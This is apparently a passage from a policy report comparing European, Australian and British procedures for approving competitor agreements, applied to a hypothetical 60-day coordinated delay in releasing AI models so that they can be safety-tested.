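By 1967 the Commission had accumulated 37,450 cases. It never had the staff to decide so many formally. Even in 1998 it had about 153 officials investigating mergers, restrictive agreements and abuses of market power.

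The Commission reduced the number of individual applications mainly by making general rules. It published notices explaining which minor agreements fell outside Article 101. With the Council's permission, it also adopted block exemptions, regulations that exempt a whole category of agreements without companies having to file individually. By 1999 there were eight, including one for joint research and development. According to the Commission, these regulations reduced applications considerably.

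Notifications still made up 58% of the Commission's new cases between 1988 and 1998. Complaints accounted for 29%, and it opened only 13% on its own initiative. The Commission ended about 6% of all its cases with a formal decision.

### What a comfort letter was worth

From the early 1970s the Commission closed many cases with a "comfort letter", signed by a director in its competition department. The letter told the companies that their agreement appeared either to fall outside the prohibition or to deserve an exemption. By the late 1990s the Commission was sending 150 to 200 of these letters a year. It closed more than 90% of notifications informally, either with a letter or by filing the case away.

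A comfort letter avoided most of the translation, publication and consultation that a formal decision required. But customers and competitors rarely had a chance to comment before one was issued, and the letter did not bind national courts. In *Lancôme* (1980), the European Court of Justice held that a comfort letter was only a fact that a national court could take into account.

| Position of a typical agreement that needed an exemption | Could the Commission fine the companies? | Could a national court treat the agreement as void? |
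|---|---|---|
| No notification | Yes | Yes |
| Notification pending | Not for the conduct described, unless it had warned them | Yes, if an exemption was clearly impossible; otherwise the court could wait |
| Comfort letter | Unlikely if the facts were accurate and unchanged | Yes |
| Formal exemption | No, within its terms | No |

A letter stating that an agreement deserved an exemption also implied that the agreement restricted competition. A judge who agreed that it did had no power to grant the exemption, which could leave the company in an awkward position. The judge could ask the Commission for information, but only a formal decision would solve the problem.

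The comfort letter therefore had much the same weakness as a business review letter. Regulation 17 let the Commission give companies strong protection, but most received something weaker because the Commission lacked the time to issue formal decisions. The same could happen in the United States if Congress gave an agency the power to grant full immunity for AI safety agreements but did not fund enough staff.

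### The case for abolition

In April 1999 the European Commission proposed to end notification. Its main objection was that notifications took up the time it needed to pursue serious cartels, which almost never notified their agreements. In more than 35 years, it had issued only nine decisions prohibiting a notified agreement that nobody had complained about.

That figure is good evidence that notification did not uncover cartels, since companies that secretly fix prices have no reason to notify the Commission. It is weaker evidence that notification achieved nothing, because companies may have dropped harmful clauses before filing or changed them when officials objected, and neither would appear among the nine prohibitions.

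Notification also obstructed national enforcement. A company facing a lawsuit or an investigation in its own country could notify the Commission of the agreement, and the national proceedings would often stop because only the Commission could decide on an exemption. The law firm WilmerHale (2002) reported that companies had at times used notification merely to suspend or delay national investigations.

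The Bundeskartellamt, Germany's competition authority, had suggested keeping authorisation but sharing the work. National authorities would grant exemptions in cases centred on their own countries, and the Commission would keep cases of wider importance. The Commission replied that this would redistribute the notifications without reducing them. A national decision also had no force abroad, so it would be of little use for agreements that covered several countries.

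Another proposal, similar to the American shipping procedure, was to extend to all agreements a procedure that some block exemptions already included. Companies could notify an agreement that the regulation neither exempted nor banned, and it became exempt if the Commission did not object within six months. The Commission refused because automatic approval would give companies a powerful incentive to file, and it did not have the staff to check large numbers of filings before the deadline. The FMC had similar trouble with a single complicated filing in the Gemini case.

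The Commission wanted to keep prior approval for only one type of agreement, joint ventures in which companies invest heavily in shared production. Once companies have combined their factories, an authority cannot easily separate them.

### Objections about legal certainty

German critics were especially hostile to the proposal. The Monopolies Commission, an independent adviser to the German government, and law professors such as Ernst-Joachim Mestmäcker and Wernhard Möschel objected that companies would have to rely on their own lawyers' opinions instead of an official decision. They also argued that the treaty's phrase "declared inapplicable" required a declaration by an authority, and that the conditions in paragraph 3 were too open-ended for ordinary courts to apply directly.

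The European Commission answered that decades of decisions and judgments had made the conditions much clearer, and that wider block exemptions would cover most agreements. It added that companies would even gain some certainty, because they could enforce a lawful agreement in court from the day they signed it. The Commission also planned to issue favourable decisions in exceptional cases that raised new questions.

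This was a good answer for companies with ordinary agreements. Few of them received a formal exemption under the old system, so they had less certainty to lose than the critics implied. It was less convincing for companies with a new kind of agreement, because they had no precedent or block exemption to consult. The Commission has since partly accepted this criticism, and in 2022 it made guidance letters on novel questions easier to obtain.

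### The system since 2004

The Council adopted the reform as Regulation 1/2003, which took effect in May 2004. Companies now assess their own agreements. An agreement that meets the four conditions is lawful without anyone's approval, and one that fails them is unlawful from the start. The Commission, national authorities and national courts can all apply all of Article 101, including paragraph 3. In a dispute, a company that relies on paragraph 3 must prove its agreement meets the conditions.

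Block exemptions remain, so many companies need only check whether their agreement fits an exempted category and stays below a market-share limit. National competition law also cannot forbid an agreement that affects trade between member states if the agreement satisfies Article 101. American companies have no comparable general protection from state antitrust law.

The four developers would have to decide for themselves whether the 60-day agreement was lawful in Europe. They could start at once, but an authority could later disagree and fine them, and customers could sue for their losses. The answer might take years, since the Commission's antitrust investigations last five years on average, according to Paul, Weiss' *The European Commission Focuses on Speed and Efficiency* (2025). The Commission has been working on faster procedures, and it planned to propose a revision of the regulation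 in the third quarter of 2026, according to MLex's *EU antitrust review to be published by European Commission in Q3 2026* (2025).

### A model of early and late review

In *Ex ante or ex post competition policy?*, Ottaviani and Wickelgren (2011) built a simple model of when an authority should judge an agreement in advance and when it should wait. They used mergers as their example but wrote that the same trade-off applies to agreements between competitors, and they cited Regulation 1/2003 as a move towards later control.

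In the model, a company proposes a deal that may be good or bad for society. The company and the authority agree on the probability *q* that it is good. A good deal produces a social gain *G* in every period, and a bad one produces a loss *L*. If the authority allows the deal, everyone learns after one period whether it is good, with *n* periods left. Undoing the deal then costs *k*.

An authority that must decide in advance approves the deal if the expected gain is larger than the expected loss:

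*qG* > (1 − *q*)*L*

An authority that waits will undo a bad deal if the remaining losses exceed the cost of undoing it, that is, if *nL* > *k*. Society then keeps a good deal for all *n* + 1 periods, but suffers a bad one for one period and pays to undo it. The expected benefit is:

*q*(*n* + 1)*G* − (1 − *q*)(*L* + *k*)

Suppose a deal lasts five months and has a 40% chance of being good. A good deal produces a gain of 10 a month, and a bad one produces a loss of 10 a month. The expected result is a loss of 2 a month (4 − 6), so an authority deciding in advance would forbid the deal and society would get nothing. Now suppose the authority can allow the deal, learn after one month whether it is bad, and undo it if so. If undoing it costs 5, waiting is better. The good outcome contributes 20 (0.4 × 50), and the bad outcome, with one month's loss plus the cost of undoing the deal, subtracts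 9 (0.6 × 15), for an expected benefit of 11. If undoing the deal costs 35, the bad outcome subtracts 27 (0.6 × 45), for an expected loss of 7, and the authority should forbid the deal at the start.

Undoing a deal is costly once companies have combined their factories, which may explain why the Commission treated production joint ventures differently. Undoing a coordinated delay costs little, because the developers only have to release their AI models. In that respect, the model supports letting a delay begin and reviewing it later.

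However, later review can discourage companies from making useful agreements. Suppose now that the deal has a 60% chance of being good, and society expects to gain 2 a month from it. The company loses 1 a month if the deal is good, perhaps because rivals copy its improvements, and earns 4 a month if the deal is bad and weakens competition. Without a later review, the company expects to earn 1 a month (−0.6 + 1.6) and goes ahead. With a later review and a cost of 5 for undoing the deal, it expects to lose 3.4 in total, because the authority would end the deal only when it is profitable for the company. The company therefore doesn't sign, and society loses a deal worth an expected 10 over the five months.

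American law makes this problem worse for AI developers, because a court that ends their delay may also award treble damages. Congress could avoid discouraging useful delays by copying the shipping rule that lets companies keep their immunity for earlier conduct.

The assumption that everyone learns the truth after one period fits AI less well, because even a year of test results would not show how many attacks the delays had prevented.

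*European Competition Policy Modernization* (Loss, Malavolti and colleagues, 2005) focuses on the authority's mistakes. In its model, later monitoring is better if the authority makes mistakes rarely enough, and notification is better otherwise. A plausible reason is that accurate enforcement mainly deters harmful agreements, while frequent mistakes also deter good ones. The model favours block exemptions when the authority is very optimistic about a type of agreement, and an outright ban when it is very pessimistic.

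This result fits the history of European policy fairly well. The Commission considered notification useful in the early years, when nobody was sure what paragraph 3 meant, and unnecessary once the law became clearer. The situation for AI safety agreements is closer to that of 1962, because officials have no past cases of coordinated delay to learn from. They would probably make many mistakes, which is a reason to examine these agreements individually at first.

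### How far the European experience applies to AI

The volume of filings is a much weaker objection to advance approval in AI, because only a handful of companies develop the most capable models and one standing agreement could cover many delays. Regulation 17, by contrast, covered most of the economy in six countries, and later in fifteen. The export certificate programme also receives few applications and costs Commerce little, though an AI safety agreement would take far more work to assess.

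The number of applications could still grow if Congress defined AI safety agreements broadly. Smaller developers, cloud companies and testing firms would also want immunity, and the threat of treble damages would give them a strong reason to apply even for harmless agreements. Congress could address this with a block exemption, a general rule that would exempt routine exchanges of technical information, and require individual approval only for coordinated delays and other serious restrictions.

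The self-selection argument applies more directly. Developers that secretly agreed to slow their releases to save money would not apply for a certificate, just as price-fixing companies did not notify the Commission. They could also hide the agreement easily, because a slow release has many innocent explanations. Antitrust officials would therefore still have to look for secret agreements, and they should not have to give up that work to process applications.

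But the purpose of a certificate is to make useful agreements possible, and self-selection does not prevent that. In the 60-day example, the developers want CAISI to test their models, so they have to reveal the delay to the government anyway. If certificates were available quickly, honest developers would have little reason to coordinate a delay without one.

Congress should also prevent companies from using an application to stall a lawsuit. The defendants in a case like *Buist* might apply for a certificate and ask the judge to wait for the result, as companies did in European courts. The statute could provide that an application does not pause existing cases and that a certificate does not excuse conduct before the application. Any temporary protection during the review should end on a fixed date, so that companies do not benefit if the agency is slow.

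A different problem is that, with few AI developers, officials would have far fewer cases to learn from than the Commission had. The agency's published reasons would therefore matter even more, because other developers would rely on them to predict how it would treat their own agreements. Once several decisions had settled a question, such as how long a routine test should take, the agency could make the answer a general rule and stop reviewing agreements that complied with it.

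## How does Australia approve anticompetitive agreements that benefit the public?

Australia still approves competitor agreements one at a time, as the European Commission did until 2004. Under Part VII of the Competition and Consumer Act 2010, the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) can authorise an agreement that would otherwise be illegal if its likely benefit to the public outweighs the likely harm. Less pollution or better medical care can count as a benefit. Neither the ACCC nor a private plaintiff can sue the companies under the provisions listed in the authorisation while it lasts.

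The four developers in the 60-day example presumably sell their models in Australia too, so they could apply for authorisation there. The ACCC could weigh safety in a way that American officials cannot, but its authorisation would not help the developers in an American court.

### From application to decision

One developer could apply for all four, or an industry association could apply for its members. The application describes the agreement, the benefits and harms the companies expect, and the people the agreement is likely to affect. The companies don't have to admit that the agreement is illegal, because a risk of illegality is enough. ACCC staff will read a draft and explain which issues to address, but won't suggest arguments or predict the result. The ACCC says it charges A$7,500, or A$2,500 to replace an existing authorisation, and can waive the fee in cases of hardship.

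The ACCC publishes the application, all submissions and its own decisions on a public register. The timings below come mostly from the ACCC's *Guidelines for Authorisation of Conduct (non-merger)* (2017), a consultation draft that it has since replaced.

| Step | Timing |
|---|---|
| The ACCC checks that the application is valid | Within 5 business days |
| It publishes the application and invites comments | 1–2 weeks after receiving a valid application |
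| Customers, rivals and others send submissions | 2–4 weeks |
| The applicants reply | 1–2 weeks after the deadline for submissions |
| The ACCC issues a draft decision with reasons | Before any final decision |
| Both sides respond in writing | 2–4 weeks |
| A commissioner holds a conference, if the applicants or an interested party ask for one | Within 30 days of the date set for requests |
| The ACCC issues a final decision | Within 6 months of receiving a valid application |
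| Legal protection begins | Usually 21 days after the final decision |

The ACCC can take up to six more months if it has issued a draft decision and the applicants agree. A conference also pauses the time limit for a few weeks.

The draft decision lets objectors answer the officials' reasoning before it becomes final, a chance the chemical traders in *Horizons* never had. At the conference, customers and rivals can put their case to a commissioner in person. Lawyers may attend but may not join the discussion, and most conferences finish within half a day.

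Applicants can ask the ACCC to keep confidential material off the register, but they must supply a public version with enough detail for others to comment on. The developers could probably withhold the details of their cyber-capability test, but the ACCC may give less weight to claims that outsiders cannot check.

Applicants and interested parties have 21 days to ask the Australian Competition Tribunal to review the decision. The Tribunal reconsiders the merits, which the American court in *Horizons* declined to do. If someone applies in time, the authorisation does not take effect until the Tribunal rules or the objector withdraws. A rival could therefore delay an agreement well beyond six months.

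Companies that cannot wait may request interim authorisation, which the ACCC aims to decide on within 28 days. It granted some requests much faster during the supermarket shortages of 2020. The ACCC considers how urgent the request is, who would be harmed if it granted or refused the request, and whether the market could return to normal if it later refused final authorisation. It does not have to decide at this stage whether the agreement passes the full test.

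The last point favors the 60-day agreement, since a delay is easy to undo. But the ACCC is unlikely to allow a seriously anticompetitive agreement on an interim basis without compelling reasons. It also considers whether the companies could have applied earlier. Developers that had discussed a standing agreement for months would struggle to explain why they waited to apply until a dangerous model was ready.

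### The public benefit test

The Parliamentary Library's *Competition and Consumer Amendment (Responding to Exceptional Circumstances) Bill 2026* (2026) describes two tests in Australian law. An agreement passes the first if it is unlikely to lessen competition substantially, and the second if it produces a net public benefit. Many agreements need to pass only one of the two, but cartel conduct, such as price-fixing or a joint limit on supply, must pass the second. The 60-day agreement would almost certainly count as cartel conduct and so need to show a net public benefit.

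The applicants must satisfy the ACCC that the benefit is large enough. Even then, the ACCC may refuse, because the act permits authorisation but does not require it.

To measure benefit and harm, the ACCC compares the likely future with the agreement to the likely future without it. If each developer would have held back its own dangerous model for 20 days anyway, the agreement adds only 40 days. The ACCC would count the attacks prevented during those 40 days as a benefit and the customers' extra wait as a harm, and it would ignore the first 20 days when measuring both.

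The ACCC does not require applicants to quantify public benefits or detriments, though it encourages them to do so in complex cases. It gives less weight to effects that are unlikely, poorly supported or far in the future. When it predicts what would happen with and without the agreement, it disregards "mere possibilities". A scenario must have a real chance of occurring, but it need not be more likely than not.

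That rule could cause trouble for agreements meant to prevent rare disasters. Suppose a delay costs Australian customers A$2 million and has a 1% chance of preventing an attack that would do A$500 million of damage. The expected benefit is A$5 million, more than twice the cost, but an official might dismiss a 1% chance as a mere possibility. The developers could answer that the benefit is the lower risk itself, which hospitals enjoy from the first day even if no attack ever comes. That answer seems right, but the ACCC might not accept it.

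### Benefits outside competition

The act does not define public benefit, but the Tribunal has defined it as "anything of value to the community generally", including economic efficiency. The definition of harm is equally broad, so the ACCC would count an increase in pollution or a danger to public health against an agreement even if that harm had nothing to do with competition.

The ACCC could therefore count it as a public benefit if CAISI's tests prevented an attack on a hospital, which an American court could not do after *Professional Engineers*. Many other countries also lack an equivalent approval process, according to HSF Kramer's *ACCC releases draft sustainability collaboration guidance* (2024).

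A benefit can count even if it does not lower prices for customers. This includes savings that one company keeps, although the ACCC gives more weight to benefits that last and spread through the community. Because the act's purpose is to improve the welfare of Australians, the developers would do best to show how the delay would benefit Australian hospitals and businesses.

Environmental schemes show how the ACCC handles a harm that falls on people outside the market. Manufacturers may agree to charge a levy on each product and use the money to recycle the products. This agreement among rivals affects prices, but a company that paid for recycling on its own would have higher costs than its competitors. AI developers make a similar argument for a mutual delay. About a third of the authorisation decisions that the ACCC released in 2024 involved claimed environmental benefits, according to *ACCC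 releases final guide on sustainability collaborations*.

### The drug companies' code

Medicines Australia, which represents makers of prescription drugs, asked the ACCC in 2005 to authorise a new edition of its code of conduct. The code regulated what companies told doctors about their medicines and what benefits they could give doctors. When rivals agree to limit such benefits, they give up one way of competing for prescriptions.

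The case for the code was that patients do not choose their own prescription drugs, so a company that wins over a doctor with hospitality may sell more of a drug that is worse for the patient. Economists call this a principal-agent problem, in which someone who acts for another has interests of their own. The ACCC lists it among the market failures that an agreement can help correct, and gives codes of conduct as an example remedy.

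The case went to the Tribunal, which ruled in 2007 that any harm to competition was slight and that the code's benefit outweighed it, despite the code's "identified deficiencies and weaknesses". The Tribunal was seriously concerned, however, that an unqualified authorisation would look like official approval of lax enforcement of the rules on benefits for doctors. It therefore authorised the code on condition that companies publicly disclosed the benefits they gave.

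The ruling is only partly encouraging for AI developers. It confirms that an authority can approve limits on competition to benefit people who are not choosing the product. But the code had little downside for patients, whereas the 60-day delay would make customers wait for better models, so the developers would need stronger evidence of a benefit. They would also have to expect questions about enforcement, because if one developer quietly ignored the delay, the public would be reassured but not protected.

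### The banks' refusal

In March 2017 the ACCC refused to let four Australian banks, including Commonwealth Bank and Westpac, bargain jointly with Apple. The banks wanted their own apps to use the iPhone's contactless payment chip, which Apple reserved for Apple Pay. They also asked for permission to boycott Apple Pay together during the negotiations.

The ACCC accepted that joint action would strengthen the banks' position, but it was not satisfied that the benefits outweighed the harm. Apple and Google had different approaches to mobile payments, and forcing Apple to open its chip could weaken the competition between them. It could also steer a young market towards phones when companies were still trying out watches and other devices. A digital wallet that holds cards from several banks makes it easier to switch banks, and switching might become harder if each bank promoted its own app.

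Uncertainty about how mobile payments would develop counted against the banks because they had to justify their agreement. AI developers would face the same difficulty in an even less predictable market. The ACCC might ask whether a delay would discourage a developer from trying a different way to make its models safe, or give the four developers an excuse to release at the same time. Their best reply would be that they delay only models over the threshold and remain free to compete in every other way.

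### Notification and class exemptions

Companies can use a faster procedure, called notification, for exclusive dealing (in which a supplier restricts its customers' dealings with others), minimum resale prices and some joint bargaining. A notification protects the company unless the ACCC objects, and to end the protection the ACCC must be satisfied that the conduct fails the legal test, according to Australian Competition Law's *Authorisation and notification*. The burden is therefore on the authority, as in American shipping, but the ACCC can withdraw the protection without going to court.

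The four developers could not notify the 60-day agreement because it fits none of these categories. Australia reserves the easy route for conduct that is often harmless and requires companies to justify a joint limit on supply before it begins. By contrast, the AI security bill in Congress would allow a coordinated delay to start on the day of the notice.

Companies that fit a class exemption need no individual approval, as with the European block exemptions. The first such exemption allowed small businesses to bargain collectively after submitting a simple form. Before that, each group had to seek its own approval, and the ACCC's *Regulatory reform opportunities* (2025) suggests that the cost probably deterred many useful arrangements.

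The ACCC plans to look for other common, low-risk conduct that it could exempt. In AI, sharing technical reports about cyberattacks is a plausible candidate. In 2026 the ACCC used new emergency powers to issue a temporary class exemption for supply-chain disruptions, covering businesses in every sector, according to Australian Competition Law's *ACCC issues first ‘exceptional circumstances’ class exemption* (2026). The ordinary public benefit test did not change.

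### The caseload and the delay

The ACCC assessed 26 authorisation applications in 2023–24, excluding mergers (ACCC and AER, 2024). That is about five times the long-run rate of American business review letters, in a much smaller economy. Australian companies get far more from a favourable answer, which may be why more of them apply. The number is still very small compared with the European Commission's backlog, although the ACCC also covers nearly the whole economy.

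The report's summary does not divide the 26 into approvals and refusals. An approval rate would be hard to interpret anyway, because applicants can withdraw at any time before the final decision, and those who read an unfavourable draft have good reason to. Others make small changes to meet the ACCC's concerns.

The ACCC says it may finish simple cases in three to four months, and it aims for three months in some cases of collective bargaining by small businesses. Two committees of business lawyers call the process "relatively lengthy" in the Law Council of Australia's *ACCC submission to Treasury consultation* (2025) and warn that it may delay commercial activity. The ACCC had already proposed to look for ways to shorten the process, some of which might need new legislation.

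Six months would be tolerable for a standing agreement that the developers submitted well in advance, since most authorisations last up to five years.

### How elastic is public benefit?

The broad test makes authorisation useful for safety agreements, but it also gives officials wide discretion. *Rethinking Green Antitrust* (Tanwar 2023) reports criticism of the test's breadth and of the "values-based judgment" it requires. An official weighing a delay of months in the release of a better model against a lower risk to hospitals has no common unit for measuring them, so two reasonable officials could reach opposite decisions on the same evidence.

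Since 2013, the ACCC has taken the view that most of the public benefits it accepts, including those that applicants describe as social or environmental, come from correcting a market failure. The Tribunal has since made the assessment of benefits somewhat stricter in a merger case, ANZ's purchase of Suncorp Bank. According to Mallesons' *Same same but different*, applicants should define a benefit precisely and estimate it realistically, and a future benefit receives appropriate weight if companies could not achieve it in a less anticompetitive way.

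This answer is only partly reassuring, because fairer dealing between large and small businesses and better ways to settle disputes have also counted as benefits in past decisions. These may be good, but it is harder to say how much of them would justify a given loss of competition.

The 60-day agreement fits the narrower approach quite well. The victims of a cyberattack are often not the developer's customers, so the developer does not bear all the harm from releasing a dangerous model. Economists would call this an ordinary market failure, like pollution. The ACCC should be more sceptical if the developers also claimed that a delay would preserve public trust in AI, because they could say the same of almost any restriction.

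A second criticism is that applicants know far more about their industry than the authority does. The ACCC deals with this partly by making applicants prove their case. It gives more weight to claims that come with evidence, including documents that do not help the applicant, and knowingly giving it false information is a crime. Customers and rivals can also use the public register to correct a misleading application.

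In most industries, those outsiders know a good deal. A retailer can say whether a levy is too high, and a bank's customers can describe how they pay. In AI, they could tell the ACCC how a delay would harm them, but not whether an unreleased model can break into a hospital's network. The register would therefore improve the evidence of harm much more than the evidence of benefit. The ACCC can show confidential material to outside consultants, and it would need them to check the developers' claims about the danger.

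## How do European authorities clear sustainability agreements informally?

Unlike the ACCC, competition authorities in Europe generally cannot authorise a harmful agreement because it serves the public. When companies began planning joint environmental commitments, several authorities instead explained how existing law applied to such plans and offered to comment on individual ones by letter. Some also tried to count benefits to people who buy nothing from the companies. AI developers would need authorities to do the same for the 60-day agreement, because many victims of a cyberattack are not their customers.

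The companies had a problem much like AI developers'. A manufacturer that switches to a cleaner process on its own may lose customers to cheaper rivals. The law firm De Brauw's *Antitrust and ESG* (2025) calls this the "first mover disadvantage". But if all the manufacturers agree to switch together, they may violate Article 101.

An environmental agreement can also be a cartel. In 2025 the European Commission fined carmakers and their trade association about €458 million for colluding over the recycling of old cars. Among other things, the carmakers had agreed not to promote information about recycling, which reduced the pressure on each to do more than the law required. The case shows that the Commission expects companies to compete on environmental performance, though it is not a precedent against sincere plans. AI developers compete on safety too, so an agreement about safety could also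 harm competition.

### Carbon storage under the North Sea

The Netherlands Authority for Consumers and Markets (ACM) has done the most to help such agreements. In June 2022 it answered a request from Shell and TotalEnergies about Aramis, a project to pipe carbon dioxide from Dutch industry to empty gas fields under the North Sea. The two companies wanted to sell the first five million tonnes of annual storage, about 20% of the expected capacity, together at a joint price under 15-year contracts. They would compete to sell the rest.

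Authorities rarely allow competitors to set prices together. But ACM's *Shell and TotalEnergies can collaborate in the storage of CO2* explains that neither company could have started this market alone, and that customers would gain more than they lost. The companies' plan to set prices together therefore met the usual conditions for an exemption.

ACM then added a second justification that the companies didn't need. Even if their customers had ended up worse off, ACM thought the benefits of lower emissions would probably outweigh that loss, according to *Shell-Total CO2 storage plan fleshes out European antitrust debate on sustainability* (Hirst, 2022).

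Antitrust clearance let the companies find more than 20 potential customers, who wanted more storage than the companies had to offer (Aramis (2023)). But clearance could not make the pipeline a good investment. In April 2025 Shell and TotalEnergies pulled out of investing in it, and the Dutch government committed €639 million to keep the project going (Offshore Engineer, *Netherlands Commits $726M for Aramis CCS as Shell, TotalEnergies Opt Out*).

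### Whose benefits count?

Article 101 allows an exemption only if consumers receive a fair share of the benefit. The European Commission takes "consumers" to mean the buyers of the products the agreement covers. Any part of a public benefit that reaches these buyers counts, but they must not end up worse off overall. ACM's second justification for the carbon store would let benefits to everyone else make up for the buyers' loss.

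Suppose the 60-day delay costs the developers' customers in one country €10 million, because they wait longer for better models. It also prevents €30 million of expected damage from cyberattacks, of which €6 million would have fallen on those customers.

| Approach, if an authority applied it to the delay | Benefit that counts | Does it outweigh the €10 million? |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission | €6 million | No |
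| UK, most environmental agreements | €6 million | No |
| UK, climate agreements | €30 million | Yes |
| ACM's second justification for the carbon store | €30 million | Yes |

The law firm Cleary Gottlieb argued for the broader count in 2023, on the principle that the polluter should pay. It wanted authorities to allow a necessary agreement that raises prices, as long as the increase is smaller than the damage to society that the agreement avoids. Buyers would pay more, but their price had been low only because other people were bearing part of the cost.

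The Commission does not think enforcers can ignore harm to customers in favour of wider benefits. It has good reason to be cautious, because companies that raise prices for a public purpose are in effect taxing their customers, and almost any cartel could name some public purpose.

The polluter-pays argument fits AI well, because cyberattacks, like pollution, often harm people who are not customers. But it depends on someone other than the developers estimating the €30 million. The dispute may matter less as AI use spreads, because more of the possible victims will also be customers, such as hospitals that subscribe to a model.

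### The British exception for climate

Under the *Green Agreements Guidance* (2023) from the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), companies must normally show that an agreement's benefits to the buyers outweigh the harm to them. Companies may count the benefits to all UK consumers only if the agreement helps to combat climate change. Oxera's *Green agreements* explains that cuts in emissions abroad also qualify, because UK consumers gain from a more stable global climate. In a speech quoted by the law firm Macfarlanes, the CMA's chief executive, Sarah Cardell, added that the buyers must belong to the wider group that benefits.

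Foot Anstey's *New CMA guidance on green agreements* lists three reasons the CMA gave for the exception: the size of the risk, the degree of public concern, and binding national and international commitments. AI developers could argue that the first two apply to AI, but no government has set binding targets for AI risk like those for emissions. The CMA also refused to extend the exception to biodiversity (Freshfields (2023)), so it seems unlikely to extend it to AI.

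Targets and official statistics also make climate benefits easier to measure. The Builders Merchants Federation, a trade association, wanted to recommend a single company to assess the environmental record of its members' suppliers. That could weaken competition among assessment firms and raise their prices. In its opinion on the plan, the CMA (2025) made a rough calculation of the climate benefit:

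- British manufacturing and construction emit about 25 million tonnes of greenhouse gases a year in the part of the supply chain that the plan would affect.
- If the plan brought progress towards the sector's targets forward by just one month, it would save 60,000 tonnes a year by 2030.
- Each tonne saved was worth about £200, after subtracting the cost of the cleaner technology from the government's official value for carbon.
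- The net benefit in 2030 would therefore be of the order of £10 million.

The officials also tested much more pessimistic assumptions. They raised the price of assessments by 50%, assumed no direct savings for the industry, and halved both the value of cutting emissions and the plan's effect on emissions. The plan still had a net benefit of £0.3 million a year.

The one-month figure was assumed rather than forecast, but the other numbers came largely from published data. An official assessing the 60-day delay would have no comparable figures, even if the CMA agreed to count benefits to everyone.

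### The open door

Companies, trade associations and charities can ask the CMA for informal guidance before they make an environmental agreement. The CMA calls this its open-door policy. If the CMA raises no concerns, or the companies resolve the ones it raises, it does not expect to take enforcement action. If it later decides that the agreement was illegal, it will not fine the companies that relied on its guidance or seek to disqualify their directors, according to Ashurst's *CMA publishes informal guidance under Green Agreements Guidance*.

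The Fairtrade Foundation received the first opinion in November 2023. It wanted British supermarkets to commit to buying extra bananas, coffee and cocoa from selected farmers for three to five years, so that the farmers could afford to invest in greener methods. The CMA (2023) found little danger to competition because each supermarket would set its own retail prices, and the scheme would cover less than 15% of British banana imports and even smaller shares of coffee and cocoa.

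The CMA did not verify what Fairtrade told it or consult other companies in the market. Its promise not to fine holds only if Fairtrade and the supermarkets withheld nothing important. Its statement that it expects no enforcement action would lapse if the scheme grew to cover a material part of the market. The 60-day agreement, by contrast, would cover most of its market from the first day.

Even a light review can take more than 13 months. The builders' merchants first wrote in February 2024, submitted a revised plan in June and an assessment of its benefits in August, and got their answer in March 2025. During that time, they improved the plan by promising to hold a competition for the recommended role within 24 months and to let users move their data to rival assessment firms at no extra cost.

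AI developers could not use the CMA's open-door policy for the 60-day agreement, because the policy covers only environmental agreements. In Fairtrade's case, the CMA declined to consider the non-environmental benefits to farmers.

### The Commission's letters of July 2025

The European Commission's procedure is more open to AI developers. In 2022 the Commission relaxed the conditions for informal guidance, which companies can request on "novel or unresolved questions" in any field. It issued its first two letters nearly three years later, on 9 July 2025, according to Arnold & Porter's *First Informal Guidance Letters on Sustainability-Related Agreements* (2025).

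APM Terminals, a port operator in the Maersk group, requested one of them. It and other operators wanted to jointly buy battery-electric vehicles for moving containers and agree on minimum technical standards for them. Larger and more predictable orders would lower the price, and common standards would let one company's chargers work with another's vehicles. The Commission had no objection, provided that the operators could still buy independently, capped the demand they pooled and exchanged no more sensitive information than necessary.

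The other letter went to BMW, Mercedes, Volkswagen and the industrial group thyssenkrupp, which wanted to negotiate jointly for licences to patents on technologies such as 5G. Many other industries use the same patents, so the group was unlikely to account for more than 15% of demand. Patent owners could also refuse to negotiate with it. The Bundeskartellamt gives guidance case by case under existing rules. It had already said in June 2024 that it would tolerate the group, according to Noerr's *Update on licensing negotiation groups* (2025). The Commission reached a similar conclusion 13 months later.

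The carmakers' case is only loosely linked to the environment, which suggests that the Commission would not turn AI developers away because of the subject of their agreement. A coordinated delay certainly raises a novel question. But the developers would have to meet the Commission's strict test of benefit to buyers, and they could not claim a small market share.

EU legislators did create an exemption for farm products. It lets producers and their buyers agree on higher prices or lower quantities if the agreement is indispensable for meeting an environmental standard above the legal minimum. The Commission must answer a request for its opinion within four months. In 2025 it approved a plan by winemakers in southern France and their buyers to set indicative prices for organic and other environmentally certified wine. The prices cover costs and a profit margin of up to 20%.

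The winemakers' exemption is a better model for a coordinated delay than the informal letters. It allows a serious restriction if the restriction is necessary, and it sets a deadline for deciding whether it is.

### Cases from 2026

Ashurst's *Environmental Joint Purchasing* (2026) describes a plan by Dutch brick manufacturers to replace disposable wooden pallets with a shared stock of recycled plastic ones that would last about ten years. All 11 manufacturers in the country expected to take part. ACM cleared the plan in January, although it covered the whole national industry, because the pallet itself made up less than 5% of the cost of a loaded pallet and each company could still buy other pallets. A large combined share is thus acceptable if the agreement does not restrict the main product, but the 60-day delay does restrict it.

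The CMA's fourth opinion, also from January, concerned a scheme run by the consultancy 3Keel, in which food producers, water companies and others jointly pay farmers for work such as restoring soil. The scheme gives farmers guide prices, which could lead them to charge similar amounts. The CMA did not expect to take action against the scheme's framework, but it left the companies to judge each joint purchase for themselves. *Narrowing the LENs*, by the law firm Macfarlanes, calls the opinion a missed opportunity but accepts that the CMA needed more detail about individual projects. AI developers who asked about a standing agreement to delay unspecified future models might get a similarly limited answer.

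A Dutch letter of July 2026 is more encouraging for the exchange of technical information. A maritime network wanted shipbuilders, suppliers and shipping companies to share data for designing cleaner vessels. Under the plan in ACM's *Informal guidance regarding the Digital Collaboration program* (2026), the owner of each piece of data decides whether it is open to everyone, partly visible, or available only to named partners. AI developers could use the same three levels of access for reports of model weaknesses.

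ACM thought it plausible that the network could carry out the plan without appreciably restricting competition, though many of the rules did not yet exist. It also said competition law leaves much room for cooperation on resilience as well as sustainability, and mentioned national security among the benefits (ACM's *Maritime sector is allowed to build vessels with a reduced burden*). That is probably the closest any of these authorities has come to inviting a request about AI security.

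### Few letters, mostly about mild agreements

By the end of July 2026, the CMA had published four opinions under its guidance, and ACM had listed about a dozen cases since October 2023. The two letters of July 2025 were the Commission's first under its 2022 notice. These figures cover only published answers, so they don't show how many companies asked.

The numbers may be small because published guidelines answered most companies' questions, because the fear of antitrust law was exaggerated, or because companies with riskier plans stayed away. According to Bird & Bird's 2023 *Sustainability and competition*, most of ACM's early cases would have been lawful anyway. The dispute about whose benefits count has therefore had little practical effect. ACM did not need to count benefits to society to clear the carbon store, and the CMA thought the builders' merchants could probably show a benefit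 to buyers as well.

### Courts and foreign authorities

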